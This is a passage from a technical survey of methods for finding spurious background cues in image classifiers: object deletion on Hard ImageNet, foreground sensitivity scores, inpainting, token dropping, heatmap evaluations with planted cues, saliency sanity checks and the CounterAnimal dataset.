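The researchers removed the object in three ways. They filled its exact shape with grey, filled its bounding box (the rectangle around it) with grey, or covered the box with a neighbouring piece of the same photograph, repeated if it was too small. If a photograph showed several instances of the object, they treated each one separately to keep as much of the scene as possible.

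For comparison they used RIVAL10, which Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*. This dataset also has hand-drawn outlines, for about 26,000 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes of common things such as birds, ships and trucks. The table shows how often a network named the object. DeiT-S and ResNet-50 have a new last layer that chooses among only the 15 Hard ImageNet classes, while Swin and VGG16 choose among all 1,000 in ImageNet.

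| Photographs and network | Object present | Shape grey | Box grey | Box covered with neighbouring piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ImageNet, DeiT-S (transformer) | 96.8% | 84.2% | 80.5% | 81.2% |
| Hard ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.3% | 75.9% | 69.4% | 67.4% |
| Hard ImageNet, Swin (transformer) | 80.6% | 61.2% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| Hard ImageNet, VGG16 (convolutional) | 71.8% | 46.6% | 41.4% | 42.9% |
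| RIVAL10 photographs, Swin | 87.0% | 30.1% | 25.2% | 18.5% |
| RIVAL10 photographs, VGG16 | 76.7% | 6.9% | 3.0% | 3.4% |

All the predictions counted in the last three columns are false positives, because the object has been removed. The figures for DeiT-S and ResNet-50 are high partly because these networks have only 15 classes to choose from, and a snowy slope without skis still looks more like "ski" than like any of the others. Swin has many more classes, including "alp", and still predicts the missing object in about 60% of the pictures. The average probability of the class follows the same pattern as how often it is predicted, so top predictions with low probability don't explain the result.

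The contrast with RIVAL10 also has a simpler cause. Hard ImageNet objects are smaller, so deleting them leaves more of the scene intact. Some are so small or so close to the edge that the standard ImageNet crop removes them completely, while it removes at most a quarter of a RIVAL10 object's area. When the crop has already removed a puck, deleting it changes nothing, and the network's correct answer on the original image was also based on the cue.

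### Relative foreground sensitivity

Moayeri, Singla and Feizi also ran a noise test, which keeps both object and background in the picture. It uses a score called relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), which Moayeri, Pope and colleagues had developed for RIVAL10. The formula is the same as for the relative core sensitivity used with Salient ImageNet, but the masks are hand-drawn:

$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

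Here $a_{bg}$ is the accuracy with noise on the background, $a_{fg}$ is the accuracy with noise on the object, and $\bar a$ is their average.

Suppose a network names 60% of the objects correctly when the noise is on the background and 80% when it is on the object. The average is 70%, so the largest possible gap is 60 points. The actual gap is −20 points, so the RFS is −20/60, or −0.33. A negative score means that noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object does.

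With noise of strength 0.25, Swin, VGG16 and two other networks scored between −0.53 and −0.01 on Hard ImageNet, and between 0.31 and 0.80 on the RIVAL10 photographs. The denominator can distort the size of these scores, as it did on Salient ImageNet, but not their sign, so the difference in sign between the two datasets is more reliable than the sizes of the scores.

Object size also affects this test, so the researchers repeated it with equal total noise in both regions, as Singla and Feizi had done. Scores were still lower on Hard ImageNet, except for the networks with a new last layer at low noise levels, where scores were about the same on both datasets.

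On RIVAL10, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues found the lowest RFS in adversarially robust ResNets, and the strength of the robust training made little difference. On Salient ImageNet, however, mildly robust networks scored slightly higher than ordinary ones. The RIVAL10 comparison is somewhat cleaner because all its networks had a new last layer and more than 90% accuracy without noise. As the noise increased, the RFS of transformers rose while that of ResNets hardly changed, so a comparison between the two designs depends on the noise level.

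A correction can improve RFS while barely changing the deletion test result, or the reverse. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi retrained the last layer of DeiT-S in two ways. The first, the noise training and sensitivity penalty already tried on Salient ImageNet, raised RFS from −0.19 to 0.02. But the network still predicted the class of objects covered with a neighbouring piece of the image almost as often as before (80.8% against 81.2%). The second used a balanced set of the 100 photographs per class with the strongest cues and the 100 with the weakest. It left RFS at −0.20 but lowered the rate of these false positives to 77.9%.

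With ResNet-50, the two measures even moved in opposite directions under both treatments, though false positives changed by less than one point. As on Salient ImageNet, noise training may only make a network robust to noisy backgrounds, and the network can still predict the class from a clean background alone.

### The hole left by the object

When grey fills the exact shape of a pair of sunglasses, the result still looks a lot like sunglasses. A classifier that predicts "sunglasses" may be responding to the silhouette instead of the face around it.

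Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, had made several versions of this edit for ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes. They blacked out the exact shape of the object in "No-FG" pictures and the whole bounding box in "Only-BG-B" pictures. In "Only-BG-T" pictures, they filled the box with pieces of the surrounding background, a method that Hard ImageNet borrows.

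A filled box hides the object's silhouette but can also hide much of the scene. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) reports that the object's box covers about half of an ImageNet photograph on average. A box around a gymnast on a horizontal bar would also cover the bar and much of the gym. If the object is long and thin, the box may not even hide its shape. A space bar is nearly a rectangle, so a grey box in its place looks like a space bar.

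The first table gives a rough idea of how much the silhouette matters. ResNet-50's false positives drop from 75.9% to 69.4% when the grey covers the box instead of the exact shape. This 6.5-point drop reflects the loss of both the silhouette and some scenery. Even if the silhouette accounted for the whole drop, it would explain only a small part of the errors in these 15 classes.

In the ImageNet-9 test with tiled boxes, networks pre-trained on ImageNet named the right class for 12% to 21% of the pictures, where guessing among nine classes would give 11%. Networks trained on a larger version of ImageNet-9 reached 42% to 46%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the background contains enough signal for classification, but the networks pre-trained on ImageNet used little of it once the boxed area was tiled over. It is unclear how much of their low accuracy comes from the scenery hidden along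 with the object.

In general, neither kind of fill is a fair substitute for a cue-only photograph. A fill in the object's exact shape can reveal what the object was, and a box can remove the cue as well as the object. For a small, compact object such as a volleyball, a tiled box comes fairly close to a cue-only photograph.

Xiao and colleagues cancelled some of these side effects by pasting objects onto other backgrounds, from either the same class or a random one. Both sets of images contain the same traces of editing, so the difference in accuracy between them reflects the background. The difference was 6 to 14 percentage points for the networks pre-trained on ImageNet. This comparison measures how much the background affects the answer when the object is present, so it doesn't replace a test with the object absent.

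### Effects of the fill itself

Filling in part of a photograph can change a classifier's prediction even when the shape of the filled area gives no clue to the object. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) divided 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. As they blacked out more squares, ResNet-50 more often predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". For a photograph of a flatworm, it predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black.

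The order of removal helps separate the effect of the fill from the loss of information. When the researchers began with the squares that mattered least to the prediction, ResNet-50 still changed its answers quickly. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of its new answers were unrelated to the original class. Filling the squares with the dataset's average colour, a random colour or randomly coloured pixels had much the same effect as black. Blurring them had less effect, but blurring doesn't really delete anything, since the object is still roughly recognisable in a fully blurred picture.

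These results also cast some doubt on Plumb and colleagues' tennis racket experiment, because the grey boxes themselves may have caused some of the changed answers. Jain and colleagues ran a similar test on 21,634 COCO photographs of people. A ResNet-50 was more likely to change its answers about the other objects when the people were blacked out than a transformer was when the same regions were removed from its input without any fill.

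This bias probably makes the false-positive rates for Hard ImageNet too low. A strange patch pushes the network towards "crossword puzzle", and the deletion test doesn't count that as an error because the network no longer predicts the missing object. The bias therefore can't explain the high rates in the table, although the silhouette may still have raised the rate for grey shapes. The bias should also be weaker on Hard ImageNet than in the experiment with scattered squares, since Jain and colleagues found less of it with very large patches.

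The comparison between network designs is less certain. In the table, the transformers predict the missing object more often than the convolutional networks do, which suggests that they rely more on background. But Jain and colleagues found that blacking out pixels disrupts a vision transformer's predictions much less than a ResNet-50's. The convolutional networks may have fewer false positives simply because the grey patches disrupt their predictions more, and the table can't separate these two explanations.

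One remedy is to retrain the network on pictures with missing squares. ResNet-50 changed its answers far less often after training with half the squares blacked out. But the tester wanted to find the original network's faults, and the retrained network may have learned to use different cues.

### Painting the object out

A generative model can fill the hole with something plausible. Fatima and colleagues did this for ImageNet's validation photographs. They used a model called Segment Anything to trace the object inside its bounding box, widened the resulting mask slightly, and used a second model, LaMa, to paint over the masked area to match its surroundings. They then measured ConvNeXt-B's accuracy for each class on the painted pictures.

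Snorkel, volleyball, canoe, geyser and gondola were among the classes that the network still recognised best once the object was removed. Snorkel and volleyball are also in Hard ImageNet, and the result for "gondola" is consistent with the real canal photographs that misled the robust ResNet-50. Accuracy was low for many dog breeds once the dog was removed.

The researchers compared these accuracies with two scores for each class. The size score is the average share of the photograph that the object's box covers. The centre score is 1 minus the larger of the object's horizontal and vertical distances from the middle of the picture, averaged over the class. Both scores correlated negatively with accuracy after removal, and their product had the strongest correlation. Classes with small, off-centre objects were thus easier to name without the object. Fatima and colleagues call the correlation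 rather weak and point out that classes also differ in how hard they are to recognise.

This weak correlation doesn't show that small objects make a network rely on the background. Removing a large object removes more of the scene, so accuracy should fall further for large objects even if the network used every background equally. The tracing program also has trouble with small, thin objects such as insects, and the network may still recognise an object if parts of it remain in the picture.

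A second experiment avoids both problems by keeping the object and changing only its size and background. The researchers cut out the object with its box, resized it and pasted it into the centre of a painted picture. When objects filled one sixteenth of the image, ConvNeXt-B recognised 59.6% of them on their own background and 20.2% on a random one. When they filled a quarter of the image, it recognised 79.8% and 67.4%. The random background therefore lowered accuracy by 39 points for the small objects and 12 for the large ones. Since the pasting leaves the same kind of edges in both cases, this is much better evidence that size matters, at least at prediction time.

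Painting comes closest of all these edits to a cue-only photograph, because it leaves neither a flat patch nor a clear silhouette and keeps most of the scene. But it can't guarantee that the object is gone. Objects without a box stay in the picture, and a shadow or a reflection in the water may still reveal a canoe that has been removed. ImageNet's boxes seem mostly complete, with an average IoU of 0.87 against an automatic detector's boxes, but the average was below 0.8 in 139 classes. Painted pictures therefore need the same check by eye as the photographs in Spurious ImageNet before each answer can count as a false positive.

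### Dropping image patches

With a vision transformer, a tester can delete part of a photograph without filling the gap. The model cuts the photograph into patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers (a token) that includes its position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so the tester can leave out those for the deleted part. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so the tester has to fill the gap.

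When Jain and colleagues dropped tokens from a small transformer, it kept its original prediction or switched to a related class, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm, rather than shifting towards mazes and crosswords. An ordinary transformer is trained only on complete photographs, so a partial set of tokens could be as far from its training data as a black square is from a ResNet's. To check, the researchers trained another copy with half the tokens missing, and it behaved almost the same as the original.

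If the network is a transformer and the object's mask is accurate, dropping every token that touches the object gives a good substitute for a cue-only photograph. The remaining tokens keep their positions, so the gap still shows the object's rough outline in steps of 16 pixels. The method also removes a little scenery around the object, which matters most when the cue touches the object, as a face touches sunglasses.

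Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use dropped tokens differently. They remove one of the 196 tokens at a time and record how far the probability of the correct class falls:

$$\Delta_k = \hat y - \hat y_{-k}$$

Here $\hat y$ is the probability for the full photograph and $\hat y_{-k}$ is the probability without token $k$. The score is the largest drop outside the object's bounding box divided by the largest drop inside it. If the most influential patch outside the box lowers the probability by 6 points and the most influential patch inside lowers it by 3, the score is 2. A score above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box.

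They tested three versions of one transformer, each trained by a different method. Among photographs that all three classified correctly, "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the highest average scores in every version, with 4.99, 3.84 and 3.35 in the version trained on labels. "Balance beam", "volleyball" and "miniskirt" also appear in at least one of the top-ten lists. Five of the 15 Hard ImageNet classes therefore appear in a test that uses neither the robust ResNet-50 nor the workers' votes on its neurons.

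However, the score is biased upwards for small objects. If a ball fills four of the 196 patches and every patch's influence is random, the most influential patch lies outside the box 98% of the time. The version trained on labels had an average score of 0.88 when the box covered at most 40 patches and 0.51 when it covered 121 to 160. Chance could produce this pattern, though Kang and colleagues take it as a sign that the score detects spurious cues better when objects are small.

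The score also depends on how much the annotators enclosed in each box. For "rapeseed", some boxes contain a few plants and others the entire field, so the most influential patch outside a box may just show more rapeseed. A second score, which compares the average drop outside the box with the average inside, avoids the problem with small boxes but not this one. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated either score against known spurious cues.

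Removing one patch at a time cannot replace testing on a cue-only photograph, because the object stays in the picture. It can even miss a cue that the network depends on. If snow covers half of a skiing photograph, the remaining snow makes up for any one missing patch, so each patch seems to matter very little.

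## Heatmaps tested on models with a known fault

Dropping patches one at a time, as Kang and colleagues did, takes almost 200 runs of the network per photograph. A gradient heatmap scores every pixel after one forward and one backward pass, and it needs no masks or new photographs. But nobody knows what the correct heatmap of an ordinary network looks like, so a convincing heatmap is weak evidence of what the network relies on. Researchers can test heatmaps by deliberately giving a network a fault and checking whether its heatmaps reveal that fault.

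### From gradients to a heatmap

The simplest heatmap shows how strongly the logit of a class responds to each pixel:

$$E_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of one pixel, and $E_i$ is how much the logit of class $k$ changes per unit change in that pixel. This rate holds only for very small changes.

A gradient heatmap can miss a cue that the network uses. Suppose a network measures the amount of red plastic, $a$, and adds $3a$ points to the "hummingbird" logit until $a$ reaches 1, after which the contribution stays at 3. In a photograph with $a = 2$, making the feeder slightly paler doesn't change the logit, so the gradient is zero. Yet removing the feeder would lower the logit by 3 points.

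Integrated Gradients, a popular variant, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a neutral picture $\bar x$, usually a black one, to the photograph:

$$E^{\mathrm{IG}}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_k\big(\bar x + t(x-\bar x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the example, $a$ rises from 0 to 2 along the path. The slope is 3 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 1.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the full 3 points. SmoothGrad, another variant, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the photograph. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values at each layer on the way back through the network, which makes the heatmap much cleaner.

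Grad-CAM, which helped to find the cues for Spurious ImageNet, works with the coarse grids of the last convolutional layer instead of with pixels. Let $A^j_{uv}$ be the value of grid $j$ in cell $(u,v)$, and $Z$ the number of cells. Grad-CAM first gives each grid a weight, then adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part:

$$\gamma_{kj} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial A^j_{uv}}, \qquad L_{uv} = \Big[\sum_j \gamma_{kj}\,A^j_{uv}\Big]_+$$

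In a ResNet-50, each feature $\phi_j$ is the average of a grid with 49 cells, so $\gamma_{kj}$ is $w_{kj}/49$. Before clipping, the 49 Grad-CAM values therefore add up to the logit minus its constant $b_k$. This makes Grad-CAM easy to interpret as a division of the logit among the cells, but only at the last layer. The earlier layers have already mixed in information from a much wider area, so some of the value of a bright cell over the bird may come from the feeder beside it. The masks of Salient ImageNet, which show single grids $A^j$ without any gradient, have the same weakness.

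### Planting the fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate a child's age group from a hand X-ray, grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, or tell ten dog breeds apart. They planted one of three cues in the training pictures of a single class: a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for instance, the letters "MGH" appeared only on pictures of the pre-puberty group.

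The researchers then checked that each network had learned the cue. They added it to pictures that lacked it and that the network had assigned to another class, and counted how many moved to the cue's class:

$$\mathrm{SC} = P\big(h(x \oplus s) = k \;\big|\; h(x) \neq k\big)$$

where $h$ is the network's answer and $x \oplus s$ the picture with the cue added. A network with a score above 0.85 counted as faulty. One with a score below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as sound. This score is a test of sufficiency by editing, so the evidence that a network has the fault doesn't depend on any heatmap.

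They tested three families of explanation:

- *Feature attribution* produces heatmaps. The study used the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM.
- *Concept activation* starts from a set of example pictures that share something the user chooses, such as a tag. A linear classifier learns to separate them from other pictures by the network's internal values, which gives a direction $\theta$ for "tag". The product $\nabla f_k \cdot \theta$, with the gradient taken with respect to those internal values, then measures how much a step in that direction would raise the class's logit.
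- *Training point ranking* lists the training pictures that most influence the network's error on a given test picture. If a tagged X-ray brings up mostly other tagged X-rays, the network probably uses the tag.

To score a heatmap, the researchers compared it with an ideal one that marks only the cue. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures $A$ and $B$ patch by patch:

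$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B) = \frac{c_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{c_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\times\frac{c_2 + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{c_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the average brightnesses of the two patches, $v_A$ and $v_B$ their variances, $\mathrm{cov}(A,B)$ their covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ small constants. By the paper's rule of thumb, values from 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high.

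The table shows how closely the heatmaps of pictures containing the cue resembled the ideal heatmap. The middle column is a control, with the result for sound networks, which don't use the tag even when it is in the picture.

| Task and heatmap | Tag, faulty network | Tag, sound network | Blur, faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Hands, SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
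| Hands, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Hands, Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Knees, gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Knees, SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Knees, Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Knees, Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Dogs, gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Dogs, SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Dogs, Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
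| Dogs, Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.35 |

For faulty networks, the similarity was 0.47 to 0.88 with the tag and 0.13 to 0.35 with the blurred background. The results for stripes resembled those for the tag. A blurred background has no outline and fills much of the picture, so a person would probably struggle to recognise it in a heatmap even if the heatmap marked it correctly.

Part of the contrast may come from the scoring. SSIM rates two evenly dark patches as nearly identical. The ideal heatmap for a small tag is dark almost everywhere, so any heatmap with large dark areas gets a fairly high score. The ideal heatmap for a blurred background is much less dark, so dark areas raise the score less. The appendix also has a second table for blur, with values of 0.49 to 0.92 under a measure it doesn't define. If that measure were SSIM, these values would contradict the low figures.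 The paper's text supports the low figures, but the size of the gap between tag and blur is less certain than the SSIM scores suggest.

### Missing a cue that nobody suspects

A person who doesn't know about the tag may look only at pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing heatmaps from faulty and sound networks on such pictures. The similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation, so the two networks' heatmaps looked much alike. It was 0.32 to 0.42 for the other three methods, which is weak on the paper's scale.

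The paper concludes that none of the methods would reveal the unknown cue. This is probably right, although the heatmaps of the two networks did differ. A person inspecting one network has no fault-free version to compare it with, and wouldn't know which differences matter. The heatmaps of two fault-free networks may also differ if the networks started with different random weights. Comparing such a pair would show how much of the difference between the original two networks comes from the fault.

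Another, simpler reason for the failure is that even a perfect heatmap cannot mark a tag that isn't in the picture. The person needs to look at a picture that contains the cue, and at the heatmap for the class that the cue triggers.

The other two families have the same gap. Concept activation detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not on the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist, they couldn't distinguish the faulty networks from the sound ones. Training point ranking responded to all three cues, but only when the test picture contained the cue. One common quality score for such rankings, the share of top-ranked pictures with the same class as the test picture, rose for faulty networks. This makes sense, because all the tagged X-rays belonged to one class, but someone relying on the score would take the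 faulty network for a better one.

Someone who browses heatmaps from a real collection is more likely to find a spurious cue than this experiment implies. About 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs show a whole feeder, so a random sample of 20 has a 96% chance of including at least one such photograph. The experiment with clean pictures therefore applies mainly to cues that are rare or missing from the tester's pictures.

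### Signalling a cue that the network does not use

The second failure occurs when the cue is clearly visible. In the table, the heatmaps of sound networks resemble the ideal heatmap of a tag detector almost as closely as those of faulty networks do. The faulty networks score only 0.08 higher on average over the twelve rows, and for dogs and the plain gradient, the sound network scores higher.

Adebayo and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to raise false alarms, which was weaker for concept activation. The dark areas probably inflate the scores in both columns, so neither the 0.76 for a sound network nor the high scores for faulty networks mean that the heatmaps clearly mark the tag. Either way, a single heatmap with a bright tag is weak evidence that the network uses the tag, because some kinds of heatmap highlight sharp edges and high contrast in any network, and a tag has both.

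The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some were warned that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue. Participants who saw no explanation gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4, whether or not they had been warned, and those who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps gave it a 3. Only participants who saw concept activation explanations and had been warned gave it a 2. The paper concludes that the heatmaps were ineffective, since a 3 is not a rejection. The heatmaps were still a little better than no explanation, because participants who saw them rated the sound classifier higher, at 4, whether or not they had been warned.

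This study tested networks with ordinary training. The heatmaps behind Spurious ImageNet and Salient ImageNet came from adversarially robust networks and from methods the study didn't test, so its figures don't apply directly to those heatmaps.

### The randomisation test of 2018

The dispute about heatmaps began before these experiments. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed as a minimum requirement that a heatmap explaining what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a normal network.

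The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, and their heatmaps looked almost the same even when all the weights were random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its values became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the heatmap still showed the bird's outline. Someone who displays only the size of the values, as many programs do, could mistake that heatmap for a valid explanation.

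A very small network shows where such outlines come from. It slides one filter $w$ of 3 by 3 weights over a grey picture, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{p=-1}^{1}\sum_{q=-1}^{1} a_{i+p,\,j+q}\,w_{pq}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions with a positive result and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly coloured area, the nine values of $a$ are all the same, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. At an edge some are 1 and others 0, and the gradient changes. The heatmap therefore shows the edges in the picture even if the filter is random. A heatmap that follows the outline of a feeder can come from the network's architecture alone.

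### The replies

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the task. A photograph of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network should respond to it and a random network may too. Their heatmaps can therefore look alike even when the method has no fault.

Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the heatmaps of trained and untrained networks ought to differ. In one, each picture consisted of two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The heatmaps of an untrained network covered both halves. After training, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation marked only the espresso. Guided Backpropagation had failed the same kind of test in 2018. The evidence is mainly example heatmaps rather than an error rate, but it is enough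 to show that the earlier failure wasn't a fixed property of the method. Yona and Greenfeld accept the basic requirement that heatmaps depend on what a network has learned, but suspect that it is too weak to tell good methods from bad ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with the 2018 test's scoring. A method scores better when its heatmaps before and after randomisation are less similar. Two heatmaps of pure noise have a covariance near zero, so the second factor of the SSIM formula is about $c_2/(c_2 + v_A + v_B)$, which is close to zero. A method that returned fresh noise for every network would therefore get almost the best possible score. Plain gradients are noisy in large networks, which may partly explain their high scores.

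Randomising the top layers also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no layer above them can, whether its weights are learned or random. Strong signals from the lower layers tend to stay strong. Suppose random weights combine two groups of units of the same size, one at least ten times as active as the other. By a theorem in the paper, when the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution matches or exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. A faithful heatmap should therefore look partly the same after this randomisation, but under the 2018 test that similarity counts against the heatmap.

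Binder and colleagues compared the ranking with the results of a different test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the areas that each heatmap rated highest with blurred copies and recorded how far the class probability fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the 2018 order. This test isn't decisive either, because editing the photograph has side effects. The researchers conclude that randomisation works as a yes-or-no check, but not as a way to rank the methods that pass it.

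Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One version averages over noisy copies of the input, which reduces the influence of noise. The other avoids comparing two heatmaps for similarity. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, a 2025 study of satellite and aerial images, gives the formula:

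$$\Psi = \frac{\xi\big(E(x, f_{\mathrm{random}})\big) - \xi\big(E(x, f)\big)}{\xi\big(E(x, f)\big)}$$

where $\xi$ is the entropy of the heatmap's values, a measure of how widely they spread. A method that returned noise for every network would now score about zero, because its heatmaps would be equally complex before and after. The repair fixes the scoring, but a high score still shows only that the heatmap depends on the weights. It doesn't show that the bright area is the one the network used.

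Researchers still use the original test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it as a measure of fidelity to the model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and finds little similarity between the heatmaps before and after randomisation. The paper takes this as a sign that the heatmaps highlight the regions the model uses, but that inference is too strong given Binder and colleagues' result about noise.

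### What the impossibility theorems prove

The randomisation tests judge methods by experiment. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked instead what one can logically infer from a heatmap. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its values add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of baseline inputs $\mu$:

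$$\sum_i E_i(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

A method is *linear* if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, it gives each feature the value it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory, are complete and linear. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The theorem also assumes that the inputs can vary continuously around $x$, and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user cares about, which is usually true of a black picture. It further assumes that the class of possible models includes many piecewise linear functions, as the class of moderately sized neural networks does.

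In this example, the input is a single pixel with the value 0.5, and the baseline is black (0). The output of each of the three models below follows straight lines between the points in the table and continues in the same direction beyond 0.5.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.25 | Output at 0.5 | Integrated Gradients | Effect of making the pixel brighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
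| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

All three models get the same value because completeness fixes it at $1 - 0$. This value alone doesn't show whether the output depends on the pixel near 0.5, or in which direction.

The general argument has the same form. A model that is sensitive to a feature and one that is not can produce the same heatmap. Suppose a user who sees that heatmap flags the model as sensitive with probability $q$. The user then correctly flags the sensitive model with probability $q$ and correctly clears the insensitive one with probability $1-q$. In the worst case, these two rates therefore add up to at most 1, which the user could also achieve by ignoring the heatmap and flipping a biased coin.

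This result is strong as a claim about guarantees but weaker as evidence about everyday use, because it allows for any model in the class, including odd ones that training may never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this by showing that the methods also fail on average, in theory for a family of polynomials and in experiments on eight standard datasets. The theorem also concerns only how the output behaves near the given input. In the example, Integrated Gradients correctly attributes one point to the change from black to 0.5. That is useful to someone who wants to know the effect of that change, but few people would consider a black picture a good stand-in for a garden without a feeder.

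*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A cue and its object do correlate, but the paper's worked cases are statistical models such as lasso and random forests, so the result applies only indirectly to the heatmap of one trained image network.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model many times on suitable inputs. They report that this simple approach can outperform complex attribution methods for spurious features. Testing a classifier on cue-only photographs is a form of this approach.

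### The horse classifier, and what followed the heatmap

The best argument for heatmaps is that they have revealed real faults. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors*, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) studied a classifier that recognised horses partly by a photographer's tag in the picture. Heatmaps highlighted the tag, and the researchers edited images to confirm that the classifier relied on it. Nobody had planted this cue, and the classifier's answers on ordinary test photographs would not have revealed it.

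The case is consistent with the experiments on planted cues. Heatmaps did best there when the cue was small and had a clear outline, as a tag does. The tag was also present in photographs that the researchers inspected. If the horse pictures had shared a slight blur instead, the heatmaps would probably have been of little use.

The edits were also essential because a heatmap can mark a tag that has no effect on the answer, as the sound networks in the table show. Deleting the tag from photographs of horses tests whether it is necessary for the answer, and adding it to photographs of other things tests whether it is sufficient. A heatmap can't distinguish necessity from sufficiency, because it describes one photograph that contains both the horse and the tag.

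A heatmap is therefore an easy way to find a cue that the classifier may be using. To make this evidence more reliable, a tester can choose photographs that vary widely, compute the heatmap for the class in question, and compare it with the heatmap of a network known not to use the cue. To measure the cue's effect, the tester has to count how often changing the cue changes the classifier's answer, or how often the cue alone triggers the class. The tester has to choose the photographs for that count without consulting the heatmap or the classifier.

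## CounterAnimal: real photographs with a changed background

A cue's effect can also be measured without heatmaps or editing, by comparing photographs of the same kind of animal against different backgrounds. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built the CounterAnimal dataset for this in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. It includes, for example, polar bears on snow and on grass. Since the animal is always present, the comparison tests whether the background is needed, not whether it is sufficient.

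### How the researchers chose the backgrounds

Wang and colleagues took animal names from ImageNet-1k and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife. They discarded photographs that showed the wrong animal or several kinds of animal, and those where the animal was mostly hidden or filled too little of the picture. They sorted the rest by hand into 14 kinds of background, such as water, snow, grass, sky or a person.

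The researchers chose which backgrounds to compare using the accuracy of a CLIP model, ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images. The model matched each photograph against 1,000 captions, each made up of "A photo of" and a class name. For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy became the easy group and the one with the lowest became the hard group. The researchers kept an animal only if its accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

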